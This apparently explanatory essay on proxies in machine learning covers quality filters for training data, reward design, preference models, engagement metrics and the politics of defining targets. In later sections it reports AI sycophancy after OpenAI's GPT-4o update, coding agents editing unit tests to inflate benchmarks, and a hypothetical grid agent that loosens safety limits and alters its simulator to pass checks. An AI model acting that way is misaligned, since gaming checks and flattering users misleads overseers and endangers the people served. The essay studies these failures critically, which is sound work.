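If a language model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.22, using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss. Because the next token serves as the label and nobody has to add one, many researchers call this *self-supervised* learning and treat it as a separate kind of learning. Developers still choose the text and the task, and both are proxies.

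A language model's training text stands for language, or for knowledge. Suppose that of every ten web pages with the words "bats are", seven continue with "blind", even though bats are not blind. If the model has no other clue, it gets the lowest average loss by giving "blind" a probability of 0.7. A model can therefore predict what people write very well while repeating their mistakes. With more context it can predict better, because a zoology textbook and a joke continue differently, but it is still learning what each kind of text tends to contain.

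Predicting the next token stands for understanding. In the 2023 slides, Hildebrandt contrasts the goal of language "that makes sense" with the task of guessing the next token. The contrast is fair, but learning to predict well can require real ability. For example, the surest way to predict what comes after "37 × 48 =", and after thousands of similar problems, is to multiply.

The proxy's weakness is that it counts every token equally. A wrong digit in a medicine's dose can add as much loss as an unexpected adjective in a film review. Developers therefore also test models on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and train them further, often on people's preferences between answers.

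### How a quality filter works

The web also contains spam, menus and broken pages, so developers select the text before pretraining. Many use a *quality filter*, a small model that scores each document. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe a common way to build one:

1. Choose a small set of documents to represent good text. Developers of several earlier models used Wikipedia and books. More recent choices include answers from a Reddit forum that explains things simply.
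2. Draw the same number of documents from the web crawl to represent ordinary text.
3. Turn every document into an embedding, the list of numbers described earlier.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. Score the whole crawl, keep the highest-scoring fraction and discard the rest.

Nobody has to define quality at any point. The developer picks examples, and the score shows how confidently the classifier can place a document with those examples instead of the ordinary web. For a perfect classifier,

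score = p(good) ÷ (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) and p(web) are how common such a document is in each set. Suppose history articles make up 4 per cent of the good set and 2 per cent of the web. They score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If worked maths exercises make up 1 per cent of the good set and 0.1 per cent of the web, they score 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. The filter prefers the exercises, although history articles are four times as common in the good set.

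Nait Saada and colleagues tested the common assumption among developers that such a filter works by finding text that resembles the good set. They trained small language models on increasingly strict selections. As the selection tightened, the models generally answered more school science questions correctly. But with most of the good sets, they eventually became worse at predicting the text of the good set itself, in some cases worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. This is direct evidence that a model can become more useful while getting worse at next-token prediction.

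Their explanation is that the filter removes bad text and favours the part of the good set least like the ordinary web, which also happens to be closest to the benchmarks. They conclude that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad data, and that the score measures fit with benchmarks more than general quality. This seems right for the tests they ran, though most used small models and one set of science questions.

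### A language model as the judge of quality

In a newer design, a language model scores the text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the prompt behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of filtered web text. The prompt instructs a large model to give each page up to five points for its value in teaching children "from primary school to grade school levels". A page gets points for relevance to school subjects, and also for coherent organization and clear style. The higher scores require ideas that are not too advanced for these pupils, so a good university textbook could lose points.

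The large model scores only a sample, because scoring everything would take too much computation. Developers then train a much smaller model to copy those scores and use it to score the full collection. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a language model designed for personal devices, estimates that a filter based on a language model would need about 6,000 hours on graphics processors for 15 trillion tokens, while a simpler classifier could finish in under 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors.

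This is a chain of proxies like the one at CarCorp. The small model's score stands for the large model's score, which stands for educational value, which stands for quality, which stands for whatever makes the finished model useful. Developers currently use variants of this method. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes one for a German model. For the English and French models in *Gaperon* (2025), developers trained a classifier on synthetic labels that rated text as low, medium or high quality, then used its scores to discard some text and weight the rest.

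Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how far the scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the facts and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the effect on two other filters was stronger. With a pass mark of 3, the three filters admitted between 5 and just over 7 per cent of the rewritten documents whose originals had scored 2 or less. Rewriting raised the score of a chatty review of a cup of chocolate tea from 0.52 to 2.76, still below the pass mark, without making the review any more useful in a classroom.

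Some of the increases are not mistakes, because the prompt rewards tidy writing. But the large model also seems to score too high. When students rated 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

Whoever builds a filter still has to decide whether it works. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a typical check. The researchers read the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring documents, then trained a small language model on the text each filter selected. They compared the filters by these models' average rank across several benchmarks. In practice, good text means text that raises benchmark scores, so the people who write benchmarks help define quality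 for everyone who trains on the filtered text.

### Whose writing the filters remove

Early audits found that filters favour some writers over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a filter modelled on the one for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools and from more urban, better-educated areas with more expensive homes. It had no data on the schools or their areas, but it had been trained on Wikipedia, books and news, and some students write more like those sources than others do.

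In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. They applied ten quality or English-language filters to a page from each site. One filter used rules from DeepMind's Gopher model about text features such as length, repetition and symbols.

| Websites grouped by | Removed least often by the Gopher rules | Removed most often |
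|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law (19%) | Women's fashion (47%) |
| Owner's occupation | Counsellor (16%) | Jewellery designer (42%) |
| Region | Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) |

Some of these removals are sensible. The researchers read pages from heavily filtered topics and found product lists and pages that had probably relied on pictures, which may teach a language model little. But the filters trained on examples of good text also partly selected for topic, and it is misleading to call a preference for some subjects "quality". The differences between regions are smaller. Filters for English can also discard English pages from countries where people mix languages, because they are designed as if each page had only one language.

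Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. The share of documents where the classifier found it fell roughly thirtyfold, from about 0.03 per cent in FineWeb, a large web collection, to 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, the part selected for educational value.

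The drop probably overstates what the filter did to real speakers' writing. Native speakers checked texts that the classifier had picked out from another collection and found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter should remove. The researchers' direct comparison, which tested 16 filters, is better evidence. Most of the filters were more likely to keep texts in the English associated with white Americans, particularly when the texts came from social media or song lyrics.

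Loosening the filters would not fix this on its own. More than a quarter of the African American Language texts in one collection may be unsuitable for a model to imitate or may reinforce stereotypes, and some texts that resembled the language came from companies' social media accounts. These audits of training data show that a quality score reflects a judgement about whose writing belongs in the data, but they do not measure how finished models treat the people whose writing is missing.

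### Checking patterns against outside evidence

A defender of unsupervised learning could argue that these choices do little harm because researchers treat the patterns as suggestions and check them before use. For instance, cancer researchers who group tumours by their genes commonly test whether patients' survival times differ between groups. If the grouping used no survival data, a clear difference supports it. Researchers can also repeat the clustering on new patients to see whether the same groups appear.

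Clustering is useful for exploratory work because it can find groups that nobody had thought to label. But checking those groups requires an outcome, and somebody has to choose it, just as in a supervised project. For example, splitting a clinic's patients by age might predict who needs a hip replacement, while splitting them by number of visits might predict next year's workload. Both splits would pass a test, but for different purposes.

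The outside evidence also has to be independent of the data. A developer who found groups in the insurance codes might check whether the groups differ in cost. They probably would, because the codes help determine what the insurer pays, and the check would seem to confirm that the groups were illnesses. Laboratory results or a new examination of some patients would be a better test, since neither depends on the bill.

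Benchmarks are even less independent when developers use them to choose a filter. Nait Saada and colleagues got the best results on their science questions by using those same questions as the examples of good text. This is a reasonable way to improve a score, but it makes the score weaker evidence of general ability.

A filter also differs from an exploratory grouping because its results take effect immediately. It discards pages without anyone reading them, and the finished model gives little sign of what is missing. Developers can still test the decision by training a model on the discarded text. *From Data to Device* uses German benchmarks to compare six trial models trained on 20 billion tokens each, one of them on discarded text. Such a comparison can reveal the loss of a dialect only if some of the benchmark questions use it.

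## How a goal becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no labelled examples, but somebody still has to write the *reward function*, the rule that scores what a program does and stands for what the developer wants done. Most researchers never face this task because, as Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they mostly report results on standard problems whose rewards somebody else has already written. In a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

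### What a single number can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis is the informal claim that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Researchers have since worked out which goals it covers.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate what a designer wants from the reward meant to convey it. In one version, the designer sorts every possible way of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward function expresses the task if each acceptable way earns a higher total than each unacceptable one. The paper considers *Markov* rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning and depend on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier.

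Some tasks have no such reward. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and can turn left or right in each. Its owner wants it to turn left in one room and right in the other, in either order. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The acceptable routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, while the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. Each pair of routes adds up to the same total, L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂. If both acceptable routes earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger total, so no choice of the four numbers works.

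The obstacle disappears if the robot remembers its first turn, because the reward in the second room can then depend on that turn. Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They also show a limitation that is harder to get around, which is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where a program will run may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if the goal is clear.

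Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a designer's preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of events, and between gambles over them. On their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
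- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of a third outcome, C, is mixed into both.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, but can't change it in any other way.

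The first four conditions come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth allows value to build up one step at a time:

value of (step t, then history h) = r(t) + γ(t) × (value of h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 on what follows. The robot owner's preferences violate this condition, because they rank turning left in the second room as good after a right turn but bad after a left turn.

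Ordinary business goals can break the other conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using no more than 1 unit of energy per booking on average. A fast trip earns 10 and uses 2 units, and a slow trip earns 6 and uses 1, so the company has to choose slow trips. Then suppose customers cancel half of all bookings, and a cancelled booking earns nothing and uses no energy. Fast trips now average 5 in earnings and 1 unit of energy, which is within the limit, while slow trips average 3 in earnings. The company switches to fast trips even though the cancellations are the same either way, which violates independence. The company could avoid this by putting a price on energy instead of a limit, but it would then have to choose the price.

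Completeness is also a strong demand. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't encode goals that are incomparable or lack a common measure. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which some philosophers think nobody can rank. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined tasks with several objectives, tasks involving attitudes to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what a program could do as well as what it does (for example, always being able to return to its starting point). They found that a Markov reward cannot express most tasks in each class.

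Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds to Silver and colleagues, who argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and that methods for handling objectives separately suit only special cases. Weighted sums do cover many tasks, and extra memory helps with some of the others, but no theorem determines the weights.

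Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. The size of the rewards relative to each other does matter, because in a real system it determines how much of one thing, such as safety, the system will give up for another, such as speed.

Hildebrandt objects that the reward hypothesis swaps the goal and its proxy. The objection applies less to this later work, which starts with the designer's preferences and treats the reward as a way to express them. It applies more to developers who write a reward without first working out what they prefer.

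### Putting a price on a crash

Suppose a developer gives a driving program 1 point per kilometre and takes away 1,000 points for a crash. A parked car earns 0. On a 10 km trip with a probability p of crashing,

expected reward = 10 − 1,000p

This is above 0 whenever p is below 0.01. Driving therefore scores better than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in 100, or less than once per 1,000 km. The two numbers set this threshold even if the developer never considered it. For driving to score better only when a car goes more than a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be 1,000,000 points.

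In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues used this kind of calculation to check published research. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. For example, if a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 points for a crash, a car that crashes after 5 km scores 2 points, while a parked car scores 0.

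The other two reward functions ranked the parked car higher, but none of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score as well as a parked one.

These were research systems, and one of them drove in a racing game, so the figures don't describe cars on the road. A small crash penalty can also be useful during training, because a program that can't yet drive will crash often, and a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the developer has to decide the true value.

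Thirteen of the 19 papers also gave points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. This practice, called *reward shaping*, gives the program frequent feedback, which helps when the real outcome comes only at the end of a long trip. But one paper's penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Another team reported that its racing car failed to find the best line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

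Shaping can also create loopholes. If a car gains a point for every metre it moves towards its destination and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect points forever by driving in circles. If it also loses a point for every metre it moves away, each circle adds up to zero. Some shaping methods use this idea to guarantee that shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight discussed such a guarantee.

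A reward gives no weight to anything it leaves out. If a reward for driving covers progress and collisions but not passenger comfort, the program has no reason to brake gently. Knox and colleagues list many people with an interest in these omissions, including pedestrians, cyclists and residents, who don't usually help to write the reward.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a program, looked at how it behaved and adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way.

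The same paper reports an experiment with 30 people, mostly graduate students, who had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train a simulated animal on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these:

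| The animal's condition | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best strategy under this reward is to drink indefinitely, because points add up over time and an animal that stays beside the water collects 0.3 at most steps without looking for food. This happens even though the ranking looks sensible, with the best condition earning the most and the worst earning the least.

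Sixteen of the 30 participants, or 53 per cent, submitted a reward that failed to express the task for at least some positions of the food and water. When the two were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, but failures appeared when they were far apart. Booth and colleagues trace many of the mistakes to scoring how good each condition is at that moment, which 83 per cent of participants described doing. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. All the available learning methods could learn this game from a reward of one point for every step without hunger and nothing else, yet 97 per cent of participants added shaping.

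Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the learning method used to test it. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions for the same game and ranked them by how well the trained animal did. When they changed a single setting of the learning method, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. In the experiment, 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard learning method. A carefully tuned reward may no longer work when a developer switches to another method.

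The study covers one simple game, and some of its experts were undergraduates who had passed a course. People with more time and more at stake might do better. But the game had an agreed measure of success, which most real goals lack.

More recent work found similar habits. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned rewards for landing a simulated spacecraft. Ten of them chose to reward intermediate behaviour frequently rather than reward only the outcome, and they gave very different weights to distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a more orderly method, in which the designer states the objectives, derives the reward's terms from them, and then answers questions about preferences to narrow down the weights. This should help prevent unintended trade-offs between objectives, as long as the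 designer knows what the objectives are.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody has found a formula for how good an answer to an ordinary question is, so chatbot developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *preference model* to predict their choices. They then use the model's score for an answer as the reward.

A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

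probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. During training, the developer adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to the choices people actually made. Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction the same. Rearranging the formula gives

s(A) − s(B) = ln(share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

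If 60 people out of 100 prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. If 90 prefer A, the gap is about 2.2. The preference model's scores therefore reflect how divided people were. But a chatbot that simply maximizes the score gives answer A every time in both cases, so the people who preferred B never get it.

Always choosing A has some merit, because a randomly chosen user then has a 60 per cent chance of getting their preferred answer. If the chatbot instead gave each answer as often as people preferred it, that chance would fall to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. The objection to always choosing A is stronger when the same 40 people lose on question after question. Like the toxicity label of 0.6, the score doesn't indicate whether the disagreement is between settled groups. It also doesn't measure how much people care, so a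 joke that 60 people slightly prefer can win even if the other 40 find it humiliating.

Developers usually limit how far training can push a chatbot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe the common practice of penalizing it for moving away from the model it started as. With this penalty, the best balance between the two answers is

(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = (original ratio) × e^(λ × score gap)

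where λ sets how hard training pushes towards a higher score. Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often. With λ = 1 it ends up giving A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the split among the people asked. With λ = 10 it gives A 98 per cent of the time. A technical setting therefore determines how often the minority's preferred answer appears.

The comparisons are also a proxy for quality. They record which answer looked better to the people the developer hired, in the time they had, under working conditions like those described earlier. A rater who doesn't check the facts can prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

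### Clicks, views and what users value

Services with many users can collect cheaper signals than paid comparisons. A *recommender system*, which chooses the next video, song or post to show someone, often learns from *engagement*, meaning what people click on, watch or buy. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) asks what the clicks are supposed to stand for. The purpose might be to offer people what they like, need or want, which she notes are three different concepts. Clicking a thumbs-up icon is only a remote proxy for liking something.

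Hildebrandt also asks for whom a recommendation is relevant. The user, the advertiser who pays for the space and the platform that sells it may answer differently. A platform that earns money from attention has a reason to shape what people want as well as to discover it. She concludes that such systems partly create the preferences they are supposed to find.

Part of this argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about manipulation. Suppose a listener enjoys jazz and folk equally and plays half of whatever a music service offers. In the first week the service happens to offer six jazz tracks and four folk tracks, so the listener plays three jazz tracks and two folk tracks. A program that uses play counts to measure preference ranks jazz higher and starts to offer only jazz. A month later the records contain dozens of jazz plays and two folk plays, even though the listener still enjoys both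 equally. Dividing plays by offers would have avoided this mistake, since three out of six is the same rate as two out of four.

The article argues that recommendations also change what people enjoy, but it offers no experiments to support this. Hildebrandt rejects the demand for data that would prove her case, because data are themselves proxies. This is unsatisfying, since her claim is partly about what happens to people, and somebody could test that. She also doubts that behavioural targeting works as well as its sellers say, citing the *New York Times*, whose advertising revenue reportedly rose after it stopped such targeting in Europe. If targeting is that weak, its power to reshape preferences may be limited too. Both claims can still be true, because a service that controls what people see can narrow their choices even when it is bad at persuading them to buy.

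She also points out that people react to being measured. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measurement becomes unreliable once somebody uses it to steer the people it describes. Users guess how a service will interpret a click and change what they click on, so their past behaviour becomes a less reliable guide to what they will do next. Hildebrandt warns that better metrics may make this worse, but her warning is too general, because better metrics could also help, as in the jazz example.

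Experiments can compare engagement with what people say they value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (final version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based ranking and posts from a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking showed more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy. When the researchers ranked posts by them instead, anger and hostility fell, but the feed may also have shown people more posts from their own political side.

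### Users' ratings as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing people. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published an account the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

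An added signal can outweigh the main reward, even if the signal is useful. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point. Of ten users, six give the frank answer a thumbs-up and nine give one to the flattering answer. If each thumbs-up adds w points, the frank answer earns 2 + 6w and the flattering one earns 1 + 9w. The frank answer wins when w is below one third. Above that, the flattering answer wins, even though the main reward still favours the frank one.

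The checks before release used similar proxies. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to detect sycophancy, because sycophancy can make users like it more. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

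OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The account is still valuable evidence because developers rarely explain which rewards they used and what went wrong.

### Tests and rubrics as rewards

A developer can avoid relying on people's opinions by rewarding results that a computer can check. For programming, the reward might be the number of *unit tests* the code passes. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the right answer. For tasks without a single right answer, a developer can write a rubric that lists what a good response should contain and have a language model award the points. Some developers also derive rewards from written statements of the values a model should follow.

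Such rewards are harder to win through flattery, but a model can satisfy them without doing the task. Suppose three tests check whether a program can sort a list. A program that stores the three expected answers and returns them passes all three tests, although it can't sort a fourth list. A model that can edit the tests can pass even more easily by changing them. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Zhong and colleagues that coding agents, which are models that write and run software, modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

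Rubrics have the same weakness. If a rubric for medical advice gives a point for mentioning side effects and another for recommending a follow-up visit, a response can earn both with two stock sentences, whatever the patient asked. A longer rubric makes this harder but still rewards only what its writer thought to include. The language model that marks the responses can also make mistakes, and training will favour responses that exploit them.

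Marklund and colleagues give a more serious hypothetical example. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The agent loosens the safety limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. It scores well on both measures while the risk of a large blackout grows. The company could forbid these two changes once it knew about them, but to prevent others it would have to think of them in advance.

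Hidden tests and tests that the model cannot edit block the easiest shortcuts. They work best for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. For sorting, a program can generate thousands of new lists and check the order of each result, but no similar check exists for good medical advice.

### Why pushing harder can make things worse

In the examples above, the proxy is useful at first but becomes harmful when a program pursues it too far. Suppose a chatbot's agreeableness, x, ranges from 0 to 10, and user approval rises by one point with each step. Suppose also that the true usefulness of its answers is 6x − x², because some warmth helps people listen but too much means telling them what they want to hear.

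| Agreeableness (x) | Approval (the proxy) | Usefulness (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −40 |

Up to 3, training the chatbot for approval also makes it more useful, and data collected in that range would show that the two are closely related. Further training keeps raising approval, but at 10 the chatbot has the highest possible score and is far worse than it was at the start.

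Random error alone does not make it harmful to select for high scores. Suppose a developer picks the best-scoring answer from a large set, and each score equals the answer's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. The chosen answer will probably be worse than its score suggests, because a high score is partly luck. But on average it can't be worse than an answer picked at random. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in quality. Selection can do harm only if the errors are correlated with something bad, as when flattery raises an answer's score and lowers its quality.

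A proxy is also safe if it ranks the available options in the same order as the goal. The clinic's costs would have been a safe proxy if care had cost 0.7 times need for everybody. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no useful proxy meets this definition when a program may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures of behaviours, though some do when its options are limited.

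A simplified reward can favor the wrong choice even when every value left in it is correct. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 3 points to a household, a clean bathroom 2 and a clean hall 2, and the developer of a cleaning robot leaves the hall out of the reward. The robot has time to clean either the kitchen or both the bathroom and the hall. The simplified reward favors the kitchen by 3 to 2, but the household would be better off with the other two rooms clean, by 4 to 3.

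Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about programs that know their environment well and maximize a fixed proxy. They compare two baselines. A program that knows nothing, such as a robot with untrained controls, falls over and does little good or harm. A highly capable program that maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world to suit it, which can be much worse. For a capable program to stay above an acceptable level of true value, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

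information ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D

D = v log₂(v ÷ b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − b))

Here v is the acceptable level, and b is roughly the level reached by maximizing an unrelated reward, with an allowance for variation. The quantity a is an upper limit on the average chance that a capable program could bring about any single outcome. When a is small, the proxy has to identify many good outcomes, because most of them will be impossible in the program's environment.

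With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. Large collections of human comparisons already contain more data than that, although much of it is repetitive. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

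The theorem holds under its conditions, but how worrying it is depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. People's preferences are much more structured, since somebody who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same value. The researchers argue that the requirement would still be very large, but their argument relies on a special case in which similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

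The same paper proves that a limited proxy can still help. For any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some strength of optimization that does better than the best uninformed behaviour, provided that some of the equally promising uninformed options are in fact better than others. The strength is the λ from the chatbot example, and the program maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the starting behaviour)

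A small λ keeps the program close to behaviour that was already harmless and moves it slightly towards a higher score. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Both methods give up some of the benefit a capable program could provide, and the theorem doesn't give a value for λ. In the agreeableness example, the right place to stop is 3, but approval keeps rising smoothly past that point, so a developer can find the stopping point only by measuring usefulness in some other way during training.

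## Who has the power of definition

The *power of definition* is the ability to decide what a concept means in a system, and therefore what it means for the people the system affects. When a clinic's software uses cost to rank patients by need, "need" means cost for everyone waiting for a nurse, regardless of what they and their doctors mean by the word.

Sociologists used the phrase "power of definition" long before anyone applied it to software. In *Definition Power of the Police*, Feest and Blankenburg (1972) studied how West German police enforced the law selectively, to the disadvantage of certain social groups. An officer called to a brawl must decide whether it was an assault or horseplay, and probably only an assault enters the crime records. If a court's risk model is later trained on those records, the officer has also helped define what counts as crime in that model.

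In her June 2022 slides, Hildebrandt refers to the "framing powers" of machine learning and asks who does the framing and whose options they frame. Her term is slightly broader than "power of definition" because it also covers the choices a finished system offers its users.

### From incomputable to political

Hildebrandt's argument has four steps. She calls the first three her cards on the table.

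1. The things that matter to people are not themselves computable.
2. People can nevertheless make them computable, by choosing proxies.
3. They can do this in different ways, and the differences matter.
4. Choosing among those ways is therefore political. It calls for deliberation, and for participation by the people who will suffer the consequences.

In her example, a developer who wants to compute justice might first replace it with fairness, then fairness with a fair share of something, and then look for something that can be compared between people. Income is the "low hanging fruit". But two people with equal incomes are not equally well off if one of them has to pay for a carer, so a developer who chose a different good would have ranked them differently.

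The first step is stronger than the argument requires. Some things that matter, such as deaths or hours spent waiting, can be counted fairly directly. The argument only requires that many important concepts have more than one reasonable measure. The third step has the best evidence, since changing a model's target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it ranked highest.

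The fourth step is the hardest, because an engineer's choice of steel also affects everyone who crosses a bridge, yet nobody proposes to put it to a vote. To support the step, Hildebrandt uses the philosopher John Dewey's principle that in a democracy, those who suffer or enjoy the consequences of a built environment should have a say in how it is built. She also draws on W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested" concepts, whose meaning people fundamentally disagree about. I would rely mostly on Gallie. People can leave the choice of steel to engineers because they agree on what a bridge is for, but they disagree about what a deserving applicant is, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that for them.

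### When the proxy becomes the real thing

Hildebrandt also claims that people come to swap the proxy and the concept. She traces the habit to behaviourism, the school of psychology associated with Pavlov, Watson and Skinner. On her account, behaviourists often treat observable behaviour, such as producing saliva or ticking a box on a screen, as what is real, and words like "appetite" and "consent" as imprecise names for it. She says they move from the claim that we have access only to what we can observe to the much stronger claim that only what we can observe exists or matters.

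Suppose a bank's developer picks a certain distribution of loans as a proxy for fairness, and a customer complains that the result is unfair. The complaint may show that the proxy is a bad one. But if the developer has come to think of "fairness" as a vague word for that distribution, the complaint will make no sense to them, because the numbers are correct. Hildebrandt compares this to mistaking a map for the territory. The mistake hides who chose the proxy and makes its consequences look inevitable, so nobody discusses them.

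Hildebrandt's most familiar example comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's work on universities. Publications and citations started as evidence of good research. Once careers depended on them, researchers began to publish the same content in several journals with slight changes, and managers began to judge quality by the counts. Hildebrandt thinks this need not involve deceit, because it gradually becomes common sense.

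The inversion is hard to establish as a claim about what developers believe. Hildebrandt supports it mainly with intellectual history, and the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed knew that their targets were imperfect. The inversion better describes how organizations behave. Staff check their work against the target every day and seldom have a reason to mention the concept it stands for, which is roughly what happened to "quality" at the car-finance company.

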